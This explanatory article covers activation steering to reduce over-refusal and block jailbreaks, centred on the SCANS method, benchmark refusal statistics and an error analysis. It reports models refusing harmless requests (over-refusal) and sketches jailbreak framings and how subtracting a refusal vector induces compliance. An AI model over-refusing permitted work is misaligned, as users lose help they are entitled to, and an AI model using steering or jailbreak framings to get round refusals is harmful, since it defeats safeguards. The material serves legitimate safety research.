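# Using a hidden-state probe to block jailbreaks and reduce over-refusal

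## Two opposite mistakes and the tools used to correct them

Companies that release chat models train them to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Models trained this way make two kinds of error. They sometimes answer a harmful request because the user has disguised it, and they sometimes refuse a harmless request because its wording resembles that of a harmful one. One line of research tries to correct both errors without retraining the model, by reading its internal state as it processes a prompt and then shifting that state to make a refusal more or less likely.

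*SCANS* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2024), a paper on a steering method of the same name, gives the example of a model that refuses a user who wants to "kill" the lights in a room, which only means switching them off. Most researchers call refusing a harmless request like this over-refusal, but Cao and colleagues call it exaggerated safety.

Suppose a model refuses a plain request for instructions on breaking into a house. The user then asks again in another language, inside a long story in which an old burglar teaches an apprentice, or with an order to begin the reply with "Sure". If one of these versions gets the model to give the instructions, it is a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to make a model answer a harmful request that it would refuse in plain form.

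Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Cao and colleagues cite an evaluation of 16 widely used models in which the models that refused more harmless requests also resisted jailbreaks better.

### Hidden states and the difference between two means

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. This vector is the token's hidden state at that layer, which many papers call an activation. Llama-2-7B, the open model Cao and colleagues used for much of their work, has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 entries.

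In these models a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's hidden state can therefore reflect the entire prompt, and the model computes the first word of its reply from that state. Chat software adds a few fixed marker tokens after the user's text, so the "last token" can mean the last token of the request or the last marker. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) treats the hidden state of the marker just before the reply as the point at which the model commits to answering or refusing.

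To find a direction that has to do with refusal, researchers usually run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless prompts through the model, record the hidden state h at one layer and one token position, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (mean of h over the harmful prompts) − (mean of h over the harmless prompts)

The difference-in-means vector is the average hidden state for one set of prompts minus the average for the other. Averaging removes most of what is particular to each prompt, such as its topic and phrasing, and leaves what separates the two sets. This takes few prompts. Cao and colleagues used 64 of each kind, and Joad and colleagues used 32. To check how much the choice of prompts mattered, Joad and colleagues compared the vectors from 100 such small samples with a vector computed from about 20,000 prompts. The average cosine similarity was 0.96, where 1 means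 that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles.

The vector v is easier to compute than to interpret. A safety-trained model refuses most of the harmful prompts and answers most of the harmless ones, so v mixes information about whether a prompt is harmful with information about whether the model will refuse it. Whether a model represents the two along separate directions is an empirical question. People call v the refusal direction because adding it to the model's hidden states tends to make the model refuse.

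### The steering step

Adding it is one line of arithmetic. While the model runs, the researcher replaces a hidden state h with

h' = h + a·v

where the number a sets the strength of the push. In the version that Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, set out, a positive a induces refusal and a negative a induces compliance, and the push applies to every token of the prompt and to every token of the reply as the model produces it. Values of a from different papers are not comparable. Joad and colleagues first shrink v to length 1 and then need a strength of 100 on one model and 2.5 on another, because the two models' hidden states differ so much in scale. Cao and colleagues leave v at its natural length and recommend values between 2 and 4, since larger ones sometimes produce nonsense.

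In an imaginary model with two-dimensional hidden states, two harmful prompts have states (4, 4) and (6, 4), and two harmless ones have states (1, 0) and (3, 0). The means are (5, 4) and (2, 0), so their difference is v = (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing v by its length gives the refusal direction, r = (0.6, 0.8). A hidden state h has a score of r·h, which measures how far it lies along that direction. The harmful mean has a score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2. The model refuses whenever the score is above 4.

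| Prompt | Hidden state | Score, no push | Score after adding 0.2·v | Score after subtracting 0.2·v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain harmful request | (5, 4) | 6.2, refuses | 7.2, refuses | 5.2, refuses |
| Jailbreak | (4.5, 1) | 3.5, answers | 4.5, refuses | 2.5, answers |
| "Kill the lights" | (2, 4.5) | 4.8, refuses | 5.8, refuses | 3.8, answers |
| "Annihilate the bed bugs" | (2, 2.5) | 3.2, answers | 4.2, refuses | 2.2, answers |
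| Plain harmless request | (2, 0) | 1.2, answers | 2.2, answers | 0.2, answers |

With no push, the model makes both mistakes. Adding 0.2·v stops the jailbreak, but the model still refuses the question about the lights and now also refuses the one about bed bugs. Subtracting 0.2·v gets the model to answer the lights question but doesn't stop the jailbreak. No other strength corrects both mistakes, because r·(h + a·v) = r·h + a × (length of v). A fixed push adds the same amount to every prompt's score, so the lights prompt, which starts with a higher score than the jailbreak, still has a higher score after any push.

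### What a fixed push does to a real model

A real model runs many more layers after the push, so nothing guarantees that it will behave like the toy. Joad and colleagues measured what happens. They assembled 200 test prompts in four groups of 50: harmful prompts that the model had refused, harmful prompts that it had answered, harmless prompts that it had refused and harmless prompts that it had answered. They then pushed Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, toward refusal at layer 20 and had a classifier called WildGuard label each reply as a refusal or an answer. For a direction computed from general safety prompts, the refusal rates were these:

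| Strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 95% | 25% |
| 30 | 97% | 59% |
| 60 | 100% | 99% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

Increasing the strength from 10 to 30 raised the refusal rate by two points on harmful prompts and by 34 points on harmless ones. By strength 60 the model refused almost everything. The choice of direction made little difference to this outcome. Joad and colleagues tried ten others, including directions computed from incomplete requests and from requests for professional advice, and at strength 100 Gemma refused at least 88% of the harmless prompts with every one.

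Joad and colleagues write that both refusal rates rise with strength, but at the top of the table the harmless rate first falls by half. Part of the reason may be that the 50% starting point follows from how they chose the prompts and does not come from a fresh run. For Llama-3-8B they do report a run at strength zero, in which the model refused 44% of the harmful prompts and 26% of the harmless ones. If Gemma's true starting rate on harmless prompts was also well under 50%, much of the dip is an artefact. The Llama figures show the rise more clearly. The model refused 58% of harmful prompts and 31% of harmless ones at strength 1, then 99% and 100% at strength 2.5.

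So a weak push can be selective. On Gemma, the two rates differed by 70 points at strength 10. But the useful range is narrow, and even within it the model refused a quarter of the harmless prompts.

### Probes and thresholds

The obvious remedy is to check the prompt before deciding which way to steer the model. A probe is a simple rule for estimating a property of the prompt from its hidden states. It produces a score, and the prompt counts as harmful if the score is at or above a threshold and harmless otherwise. The score can be a projection such as r·h, or a cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors and so compares only their directions.

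In the toy model, r·h would be a poor probe because it ranks the lights prompt above the jailbreak. The first coordinate alone works much better. A threshold of 3.5 puts the jailbreak (4.5) among the harmful prompts and the lights and bed bug prompts (2 each) among the harmless ones. Adding 0.2·v to prompts on the harmful side and subtracting it from the rest gives the right behaviour on all five rows. This is two-way steering, as in SCANS. One-way steering pushes prompts on the harmful side toward refusal and leaves the other prompts unchanged.

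The toy example has a convenient first coordinate because its numbers were made up. A real probe makes mistakes, and moving its threshold trades one kind for another. When Cao and colleagues lowered their threshold on Llama-2-7B from 0.75 to 0.70, more prompts counted as harmful. Refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 93.5% to 99.5%, but refusals of safe prompts also rose, from 9.2% to 33.2%. Two-way steering makes the probe's errors more harmful, because when a jailbreak is misclassified as harmless, steering pushes the model toward compliance, which is worse than not steering.

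### The test sets

Five collections of prompts come up again and again in this research.

| Test set | Contents | Desired behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XSTest | 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts | Answer the safe prompts, refuse the unsafe ones |
| OKTest | 300 safe questions that contain harmful-sounding words | Answer |
| OR-Bench | About 80,000 harmless prompts that look toxic, with a hard subset of 1,319, and about 600 toxic prompts | Answer the harmless prompts, refuse the toxic ones |
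| AdvBench | 520 harmful instructions | Refuse |
| AlpacaEval | 805 ordinary instructions | Answer well, according to a judge model that compares the reply with another model's |

Experimenters use AlpacaEval to check whether a steering vector has made a model's ordinary answers worse, which can happen without a single refusal. AdvBench's instructions are harmful but undisguised, and without steering, Llama-2-7B refused every one that Cao and colleagues tested. A high score on AdvBench therefore doesn't show that a model resists jailbreaks unless the experimenter first puts the instructions inside jailbreak prompts.

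Some papers also report results on only part of a test set. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) measures over-refusal on 214 of the safe XSTest prompts and a filtered subset of 962 OR-Bench prompts, while *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (2026) uses all 250 and all 1,319, respectively.

### How researchers count refusals

The two main measures are the benign refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses, and the defence success rate, the share of jailbreak prompts that it refuses or answers safely. Instead of the benign refusal rate, some papers report the compliance rate on harmless prompts, which is one minus the benign refusal rate if partial refusals count as refusals.

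The simplest way to detect a refusal is string matching, which searches the reply for phrases such as "I cannot", "I apologize" or "As an AI language model". Cao and colleagues counted refusals this way, and their results stayed close to the judgements of three people hired to read replies from two of the models. Alternatively, a second language model or a classifier trained for the purpose can judge the reply. Joad and colleagues compared both approaches with their own labels on XSTest replies. Where the three human labellers agreed, the WildGuard classifier matched them 96.3% of the time and string matching 90.0%.

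Judgements differ most on partial refusals. One model, asked how to annihilate the bed bugs in a house, said that as an AI it could not give specific pest control advice, then offered some general information. The human labellers split over that reply, and papers would score it differently. OR-Bench's own judge sorts replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* counts both kinds of refusal. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* counts only full refusals on XSTest and only explicit ones on OR-Bench.

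String matching is also less reliable on newer models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran 7,664 prompts, including harmful ones, through six commercial models. String matching put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while two judge models put it at 20.9%, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. String matching underestimated Claude Opus 5's refusal rate, at 7.0% against the judges' 11.5%, because that model phrases its refusals conversationally.

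*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a classifier for harmful content is unsuitable for measuring over-refusal. LlamaGuard-3 labels text as safe or unsafe, so it would correctly label a needless refusal as safe and fail to count it as an over-refusal.

### Over-refusal in 2026

Much of the steering literature starts from over-refusal rates that are now out of date. In the experiments of Cao and colleagues, Llama-2-7B refused 58% of the safe XSTest prompts and 54% of OKTest. Jordan tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026, and they refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the safe XSTest prompts and between 0.3% and 1.7% of OKTest. Jordan used a stricter rule, counting a reply as a refusal only if two judge models both called it one, but that cannot explain such a large gap. XSTest and OKTest have little over-refusal left to measure in models of this class.

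Models still refuse many harmless prompts in harder test sets. The same six models refused 6.2% to 32.8% of the hard OR-Bench subset and 15.2% to 45.2% of FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts. Refusal rates can be far higher in specialist subjects. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the benign biology research prompts in *RefusalBench* (2026), although that figure comes from only 12 prompts, each tried five times.

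Some of the refusals users see come from classifiers that providers run separately from the model, which can stop a request before the model replies. On the hard OR-Bench subset, such a classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts to Claude Opus 5, nearly three times the share that the model refused. Claude Opus 5.5 shows the same pattern on *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments in text. It refused 675 items, about 41% of the total, and 672 of those refusals came from a restriction on cyber content. Pushing the model's hidden states away from refusal would not remove these blocks.

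## SCANS, which uses one classifier to choose the direction of the push

Cao and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University released SCANS (Safety-Conscious Activation Steering) in 2024 and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2025. It is a simple form of two-way steering in which one classifier sets the direction of the push and the strength stays fixed. Setting it up requires no training, only 128 prompts, some averaging and a choice of threshold.

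### The refusal vector and the layers that receive it

For each layer, the refusal vector v is the difference between the last token's mean hidden state on harmful prompts and its mean on harmless ones. Cao and colleagues drew 64 harmful prompts at random from AdvBench and 64 harmless ones from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people and models to repeat common falsehoods.

The two sources differ in form as well as harm. AdvBench consists of commands, such as an order to explain how to hack into a government database, and TruthfulQA consists of questions. Subtracting one average from the other cannot separate these differences, so v probably includes some of the difference in form.

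Pushing at every layer could ruin the model's output, so Cao and colleagues looked for the layers most involved in refusal. They split the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B into an early group (0 to 9), a middle group (10 to 20) and a late group (21 to 31). For each group, they used principal component analysis to find the direction that best captures the group's vectors. They multiplied that direction by the model's output matrix, which normally turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The direction promotes the tokens with the highest scores.

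The top ten tokens for the middle group of layers included "rejected", "impossible", "reject" and "cannot", along with fragments such as "zas" and "lio". The early and late groups produced no refusal words. SCANS therefore pushes layers 10 to 20 in models with 7 billion parameters, and layers 16 to 26 in models with 13 billion.

Four words out of ten is only a hint. The output matrix is designed for hidden states from the last layer, and applying it to layer 15 assumes that the layers share roughly the same coordinates. Cao and colleagues also ran a more direct test, in which they pushed each group in turn and observed the effect. One of their two test models was Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama 2. The table includes perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. MaliciousInstruct is a set of 100 harmful requests.

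| Layers pushed | Perplexity (WikiText-2) | Safe XSTest refused | Unsafe XSTest refused | OKTest refused | MaliciousInstruct refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B, none | 7.8 | 58.0% | 100% | 53.7% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B, early | 2,946 | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Llama-2-7B, middle | 9.3 | 9.2% | 93.5% | 0.3% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B, late | 8.2 | 12.0% | 95.0% | 7.0% | 98% |
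| Vicuna-7B, none | 7.3 | 20.8% | 88.0% | 19.0% | 76% |
| Vicuna-7B, early | 15,433 | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Vicuna-7B, middle | 11.5 | 5.6% | 87.0% | 3.0% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B, late | 7.9 | 7.6% | 83.5% | 2.3% | 92% |

Pushing the early layers destroys the model. Asked how to shoot someone, Llama-2-7B produced a string of question marks and brackets.

The word lists are a poor guide to which layers can control refusal. The late vectors promoted no refusal words, yet pushing the late layers cut Llama-2-7B's refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 58% to 12%. Pushing the late layers also did less damage to general output, raising Vicuna-7B's perplexity by about 0.5, against 4.2 for the middle layers. Pushing the middle layers produced fewer OKTest refusals on Llama-2-7B and more refusals of harmful prompts on Vicuna-7B. The late layers would still be a reasonable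 choice for someone who cared mostly about the quality of ordinary answers.

### Why the classifier appends "Sure"

Cao and colleagues distrust the hidden state of the prompt's last token, the obvious input for a probe, because a model that is about to refuse a harmless question may already have encoded the refusal there. The question about killing the lights would then look like a truly harmful one. A probe that relied on this state could detect which prompts the model was going to refuse rather than which were harmful. SCANS would then push over-refused prompts further toward refusal, although it is meant to get the model to answer them.

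Two other papers support the worry. *XSTest* (2023), which introduced the test set of that name, attributes over-refusal to models being too sensitive to particular words and phrases. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, which came out after SCANS, presents evidence that harmfulness and refusal have different directions in a model's hidden states. If so, the refusal signal can be strong even when the model doesn't represent the prompt as harmful.

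SCANS therefore adds the word "Sure" after the prompt, as though the model had begun to agree, and measures how the hidden state changes. "Sure" leads into an ordinary helpful answer when the prompt is harmless, but into an answer that safety training taught the model not to give when the prompt is harmful. The hidden state at "Sure" can contain information from the whole prompt, so it may differ between the two cases even if the model was about to refuse both.

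Call the hidden state at the prompt's last token p and the hidden state at "Sure" e. At each layer, SCANS computes

t = p − e

Strictly, this is the change with its sign reversed. That makes no difference, because the reference vector uses the same order. The reference, d, is the average of t over the 64 AdvBench prompts, and the TruthfulQA prompts play no part in it. For a new prompt, the score and the sign are

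s = average over layers of cos(t, d)

sign = +1 if s ≥ T, and −1 if s < T

where T is the threshold. In the 7-billion-parameter models, the average runs over layers 10 to 31. In the 13-billion ones it runs over layers 16 to 26. For Llama-2-7B, T is 0.75.

In an imaginary model with two-dimensional hidden states, a harmful request and the lights question both have p = (6, 5), so no probe on the last token could tell them apart. After "Sure", the harmful request has e = (2, 2) and the lights question has e = (6, 2). The differences t = p − e are (4, 3) for the harmful request and (0, 3) for the lights question. If d is (4, 3), the harmful request scores 1. The lights question scores (0 × 4 + 3 × 3) / (3 × 5) = 0.6, which is below 0.75, so SCANS pushes it away from refusal.

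The numbers also show a limit of the method, which is that any misleading refusal signal in p remains in t. Adding "Sure" leaves p unchanged because later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, and p is one of the two terms in the subtraction. The classifier succeeds only if e differs enough between harmful and harmless prompts to outweigh that signal.

It is hard to judge from the original experiments whether e differs enough. Cao and colleagues plotted t for the XSTest prompts in two dimensions and found that safe and unsafe prompts formed clusters in the middle and late layers. They also showed that the two groups' cosine similarities to d separate more clearly in those layers. But they never ran the classifier on p alone or e alone, so although it works to some degree, we can't tell how much of that is due to "Sure".

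### Where the classifier's idea came from, and a doubt about AdvBench

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) had already used "Sure" in this way to detect harmful prompts. It pairs each prompt with "Sure" and computes the gradient of the model's loss, meaning how each parameter would have to change to make that reply more likely. Harmful prompts give similar gradients on certain parameters, and these differ from the gradients of harmless prompts. The detector measures the cosine similarity between a new prompt's gradients and a harmful reference, then applies a threshold. SCANS keeps the appended word, the cosine and the threshold but replaces gradients with hidden states, which take less computation because they need no backward pass through the model.

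The two detectors had nearly equal F1 scores on XSTest, 0.911 for SCANS and 0.900 for GradSafe. F1 accounts for both missed harmful prompts and false alarms. The gap means little, because Cao and colleagues chose the SCANS threshold after seeing XSTest results, while Xie and colleagues used the same GradSafe threshold, 0.25, on both XSTest and a set of real user prompts.

Using AdvBench as the only source of harmful examples raises a more serious doubt. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on last-token hidden states to separate AdvBench and similar sets from everyday instructions. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same sets. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still flagged 70% to 80% of the cleaned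 AdvBench prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o also rephrased those prompts, accuracy recovered to between 83% and nearly 100%. The classifiers had mostly learned how the harmful prompts were phrased. They had also learned trigger words, and flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts.

Wang and colleagues did not test SCANS. Its classifier can't be that bad on XSTest, since Llama-2-7B with SCANS refused only 9.2% of the safe prompts. The "Sure" step may be the reason. It is also possible that a threshold chosen on XSTest hides the problem there but lets it return on other prompts. In *Detecting What Queries Seek*, Luo, Wei and Zhao (2026) object more generally to methods that decide whether to steer by reading the hidden state between layers. They argue that these decisions are unreliable because that state holds so much entangled information.

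### The push itself

Once the classifier has set the sign, SCANS changes the last token's hidden state at each chosen layer:

h' = h + sign·a·v

For both Llama-2 models, SCANS sets a to 3.5, so it adds or subtracts 3.5 times v. This is a large push, because subtracting v once would be enough to move a typical harmful prompt's hidden state to where a typical harmless one lies. In Llama-2-7B, SCANS applies this push at each of eleven layers.

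That may be why the exact strength matters so little. As Cao and colleagues raised a from 1.5 to 4 on Llama-2-7B, refusals of safe XSTest prompts stayed between 9.2% and 10.8%, and refusals of unsafe ones stayed between 91% and 94%. On OKTest, though, refusals fell from 7% to 0.3%. Over most of this range the sign seems to decide the outcome, and a stronger push can't correct a misclassification. At a strength of 10, the replies became incoherent. Llama-2-7B began a reasonable explanation of a word's different meanings, then got stuck repeating "common".

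SCANS adds little computing cost. Llama-2-7B generated 39.6 tokens per second with it and 40.6 without.

### Results on Llama 2 and Vicuna

Cao and colleagues ran their main experiments on four models that were already a generation old when the paper appeared at AAAI. Each cell below gives the figure without SCANS, then the figure with it. The MMLU column shows the percentage of correct answers on a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

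| Model | Safe XSTest refused | Unsafe XSTest refused | OKTest refused | MMLU score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 58.0% → 9.2% | 100% → 93.5% | 53.7% → 0.3% | 47.2 → 40.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 34.4% → 7.2% | 99.5% → 97.5% | 20.3% → 0.3% | 53.6 → 53.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 20.8% → 5.6% | 88.0% → 87.0% | 19.0% → 3.0% | 49.9 → 46.8 |
| Vicuna-13B | 16.8% → 9.2% | 98.0% → 93.5% | 19.3% → 3.3% | 55.8 → 55.0 |
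| Average | 32.5% → 7.8% | 96.4% → 92.9% | 28.1% → 1.8% | 51.6 → 48.8 |

SCANS greatly reduces over-refusal. With SCANS, Llama-2-7B answered 122 more of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, but also stopped refusing 13 of the 200 unsafe ones.

Without steering, Llama-2-7B refused every unsafe prompt, so pushing it toward refusal could not improve on that. Those 13 losses must have come from harmful prompts that the classifier mistook for harmless ones, which led SCANS to push the model toward answering. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that classification errors cause this drop and leave a better classifier to future work.

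Pushing toward refusal is more useful on a model that refuses too little. Vicuna-7B refused only 76% of MaliciousInstruct prompts without SCANS and 98% with it. But on the unsafe XSTest prompts, its refusals fell from 88% to 87%.

Self-CD, which compares the model's output probabilities under different safety prompts, was the strongest rival method that Cao and colleagues tested. Averaged over the four models, it refused 15.7% of safe XSTest prompts and 22.6% of OKTest prompts, and it refused almost exactly as many unsafe XSTest prompts as SCANS did. These figures come from Cao and colleagues' own reimplementation, because Self-CD's developers had not released their code. Two other rivals, SafeDecoding and DRO, are weak comparisons for over-refusal because both aim mainly to make models safer. SafeDecoding raised Llama-2-7B's refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 58% to 75.6%.

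### Results on other models and a harder test

The most encouraging results for two-way steering come from two slightly newer models. On Llama-3-8B, refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 13.6% to 4.0%, while refusals of unsafe ones rose from 90.0% to 95.6%. On Gemma-2-9B, refusals of safe prompts fell from 19.2% to 10.4%, while refusals of unsafe ones rose from 80.0% to 91.1%. Steering with one classifier reduced both errors on these models, but did not reduce both on any of the four older ones. Both newer models had more room to improve on unsafe prompts than Llama 2 did. However, Cao and colleagues reported only XSTest results for them, which don't show how steering affected ordinary answers.

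The gains were smaller on Qwen1.5-32B, the largest model tested. Refusals of safe prompts fell from 18.8% to 14.4% on XSTest and from 39.3% to 17.0% on OKTest, still far above the near-zero rates on Llama 2.

OR-Bench was harder still. Llama-2-7B refused 91.1% of the hard subset without steering and 60.2% with SCANS. This was better than the other methods, including Self-CD at 72.2%, but the model still refused too many of these harmless requests to be much use for them. On XSTest and OKTest, the same model answered nearly every safe prompt once the threshold was right, so the classifier probably marked most of the OR-Bench prompts that were still refused as harmful, and SCANS pushed the model toward refusal. The model also refused all of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, which is consistent with a classifier that tends to label OR-Bench prompts as harmful.

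### The cost to ordinary answers

A two-way method like SCANS pushes every prompt, including the great majority that need no correction. The model would already answer a harmless question about algebra or philosophy, but SCANS still subtracts a large vector from the model's hidden states. One-way steering would leave those hidden states unchanged if the classifier judged the question correctly.

SCANS lowered Llama-2-7B's MMLU score by 6.7 points, from 47.2 to 40.5. Guessing among four options would score about 25, so the model lost roughly 30% of its margin over chance. It lost more than seven points each in the humanities and social sciences, compared with 3.6 in science and mathematics. Cao and colleagues describe the loss in 7-billion-parameter models as within 5%, which is true of the average for Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B but not of Llama-2-7B alone. The two larger models lost less than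 a point each.

Vicuna-7B lost only 3.1 points on MMLU, but its perplexity rose by 57% on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and by 65% on C4, a collection of web text. On a news summarisation test, all four models' scores for word overlap with the reference summaries fell slightly, by about 1 to 2.4 points. The paper's abstract describes model capability as almost unchanged, which is fair for the 13-billion-parameter models but generous for the others.

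Refusal rates would not reveal this kind of damage, because neither the string matching nor the three people who checked it judged how good the answers were. The fall in refusals from 58% to 9% means the model attempted far more of the safe XSTest prompts, but the quality of those extra answers is unknown.

### How the tests favoured SCANS

Cao and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.75 for Llama-2-7B by comparing refusal rates at several values on the same prompts that produced the headline figures. It would have been fairer to set the threshold on separate prompts and then run the test sets once. SCANS achieved the 9.2% and 93.5% for Llama-2-7B at a threshold known to suit XSTest, and it would probably do worse on a new collection of prompts, as it did on OR-Bench.

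For Vicuna-7B, Cao and colleagues also varied the strength of the push by test set, using 3.5 on XSTest and OKTest, 2.5 on MaliciousInstruct, and 1.5 on AdvBench and TruthfulQA. Users' questions don't come labelled by benchmark, so a deployed system could not reproduce these results. For the other three models, the strength stayed the same across test sets. Changing the strength made little difference on Llama-2-7B, so it may also have had little effect on Vicuna-7B's refusal rates, but there is no equivalent sweep for Vicuna-7B to confirm this.

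Two of the test sets also come from the same datasets as the preparation data. Cao and colleagues used 64 prompts from AdvBench and 64 from TruthfulQA to prepare SCANS, then tested it on the remaining prompts from each. No prompt was used for both, but recognising more AdvBench commands is easy for a method built from them. Its refusal rate of about 99% on AdvBench is therefore weak evidence that it would recognise harmful prompts written in a different style.

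The biggest gap is that Cao and colleagues did not test any jailbreaks. AdvBench's commands state their harmful purpose openly. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026) describes MaliciousInstruct as direct malicious instructions with very little role-play or harmless framing. XSTest's unsafe prompts are also short and undisguised. The results therefore support a claim about over-refusal and give some evidence that the model still refuses plain harmful requests, but they give no evidence that SCANS can stop a request hidden inside a story or a translation.

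This classifier could have particular trouble with jailbreaks. Some of them tell the model to begin its reply with "Sure", the word that SCANS appends. The hidden state at the end of such a prompt may already encode "Sure" as the likely next word, so appending it could change the hidden state quite differently than it does for a plain AdvBench command.

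## How the classifier's errors become refusal rates

A two-way method pushes the model on every prompt, and the classifier's output determines the direction. The resulting refusal rates depend on how often the classifier is wrong and how each push affects the model. A flagged prompt is one that the classifier places on the harmful side of its threshold. The table below names the quantities.

| Quantity | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts |
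| --- | --- | --- |
| Share flagged as harmful | f | d |
| Refusal rate after a push toward refusal | P | P' |
| Refusal rate after a push away from refusal | M | M' |
| Refusal rate with no push | B | B' |

Two-way steering pushes the flagged prompts toward refusal and the others away from it. The model then refuses these shares:

harmless: f·P + (1 − f)·M

harmful: d·P' + (1 − d)·M'

One-way steering leaves the unflagged prompts alone, so B takes the place of M:

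harmless: f·P + (1 − f)·B

harmful: d·P' + (1 − d)·B'

Flagged prompts get the same push under both methods, so their terms cancel when we subtract one method's refusal rate from the other's. On harmless prompts, two-way steering lowers the refusal rate by a further (1 − f)(B − M), which is the reason to use it. Its drawback is that it also lowers the refusal rate on harmful prompts, by (1 − d)(B' − M').

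If the push is strong enough to always determine whether the model refuses, P and P' are 1 and M and M' are 0. Two-way steering then gives refusal rates of f on harmless prompts and d on harmful ones. The model refuses exactly what the classifier flags, and its own safety training no longer affects the decision. In this case, steering reduces over-refusal only if the classifier's false-alarm rate, f, is below B, the rate at which the model refuses harmless prompts without steering. It improves the refusal of harmful prompts only if d is above B'.

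With the same strong push, one-way steering gives refusal rates of f + (1 − f)·B and d + (1 − d)·B'. Neither can be lower than its rate without steering. Even with a perfect classifier, for which f is 0, one-way steering leaves over-refusal unchanged.

One-way steering works better than two-way steering on harmful prompts. If a model refuses half of a set of jailbreaks unaided, and a classifier independently catches half of them, one-way steering raises the refusal rate to 75%, because the model can still refuse jailbreaks the classifier missed. Two-way steering leaves the rate at 50%, the same as with no defence.

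### The example of Llama-2-7B on XSTest

Cao and colleagues report a precision of 0.875 and a recall of 0.95 for the SCANS classifier on XSTest. Recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the classifier flags, so d is 0.95, and the classifier flagged 190 of the 200 unsafe prompts. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe. Since 190 is 87.5% of the flagged prompts, the classifier flagged about 217 in total, and 27 of them were safe. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, so f is 27/250, or 10.8%.

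If the push always determined whether the model refused, SCANS would produce refusal rates of 10.8% on safe prompts and 95% on unsafe ones. The observed rates were close, at 9.2% and 93.5%, which supports the view that refusals depend mostly on the classifier.

The classifier flagged 27 safe prompts but the model refused only 23, so it must have answered at least four despite a push toward refusal. The classifier flagged 190 unsafe prompts and the model refused 187, so at least three flagged prompts got through. Cao and colleagues attribute the 13 lost refusals on unsafe prompts to misclassification, but the classifier missed only ten. The push may have failed on the other three, or the model may have refused in words that string matching didn't recognise. These comparisons assume that the precision and recall come from the same threshold as the refusal rates.

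Nobody ran one-way steering with this classifier, but the formulas give an estimate. If M and M' are zero, all the refusals under SCANS came from flagged prompts. One-way steering would keep those refusals and add those the model makes unaided on unflagged prompts. On safe prompts, the total would be 23 plus 58% of the remaining 223, or about 152 refusals. On unsafe prompts, it would be 187 plus all ten that the classifier missed, or 197.

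| Llama-2-7B on XSTest | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No steering (observed) | 58.0% | 100% |
| Two-way steering (observed) | 9.2% | 93.5% |
| One-way steering (estimated) | 61% | 98.5% |

With two-way steering, Llama-2-7B refuses about 129 fewer safe prompts and ten fewer unsafe ones than with one-way steering. One-way steering would be pointless here because the model already refuses every unsafe prompt.

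The benefit of steering depends heavily on B, which was very high for Llama-2-7B. The six commercial models in Jordan's August 2026 tests refused at most 2.8% of the same safe prompts. With f at 10.8%, strong two-way steering would make over-refusal about four times as common in a model that refuses 2.8%. A classifier built on a different model would have a different f. With SCANS, Llama-3-8B refused only 4.0% of safe XSTest prompts, so its classifier probably flagged little more than that. But even 4% would be an increase for a model that refuses 2.8% without steering.

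### When the two kinds of error overlap

The formulas are exact if P is the refusal rate among flagged harmless prompts and M and B are the rates among unflagged ones. Published figures for B usually cover all harmless prompts, so using one assumes that a prompt's chance of refusal doesn't depend on whether the classifier flagged it.

There is good reason to doubt this. SCANS appends "Sure" to stop its classifier from treating a coming refusal as a sign of harm. If this only partly works, the classifier will tend to flag the harmless prompts that the model was going to refuse anyway, which are the ones two-way steering must handle correctly.

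For Llama-2-7B, the overlap can't matter much, because the model refused 145 safe prompts and the classifier flagged only 27. If all 27 were among the 145, the model would still have refused 118 of the 223 unflagged prompts, or 53% instead of 58%, and the gain over one-way steering would shrink from 52 percentage points to 47.

Whether the classifier and the model err on the same harmless prompts could matter a great deal for a model that refuses less. Suppose a model refuses 10% of harmless prompts and the classifier also flags 10% of harmless prompts. If the errors are unrelated, strong two-way steering has nine percentage points less over-refusal than one-way steering. If the errors fall on the same prompts, the gain is zero, because the model already answers every unflagged prompt. The average false-alarm rate is the same in both cases, so we can't distinguish them from precision and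 recall alone. An experimenter would also have to report how often the classifier flags the harmless prompts that the unsteered model refuses.

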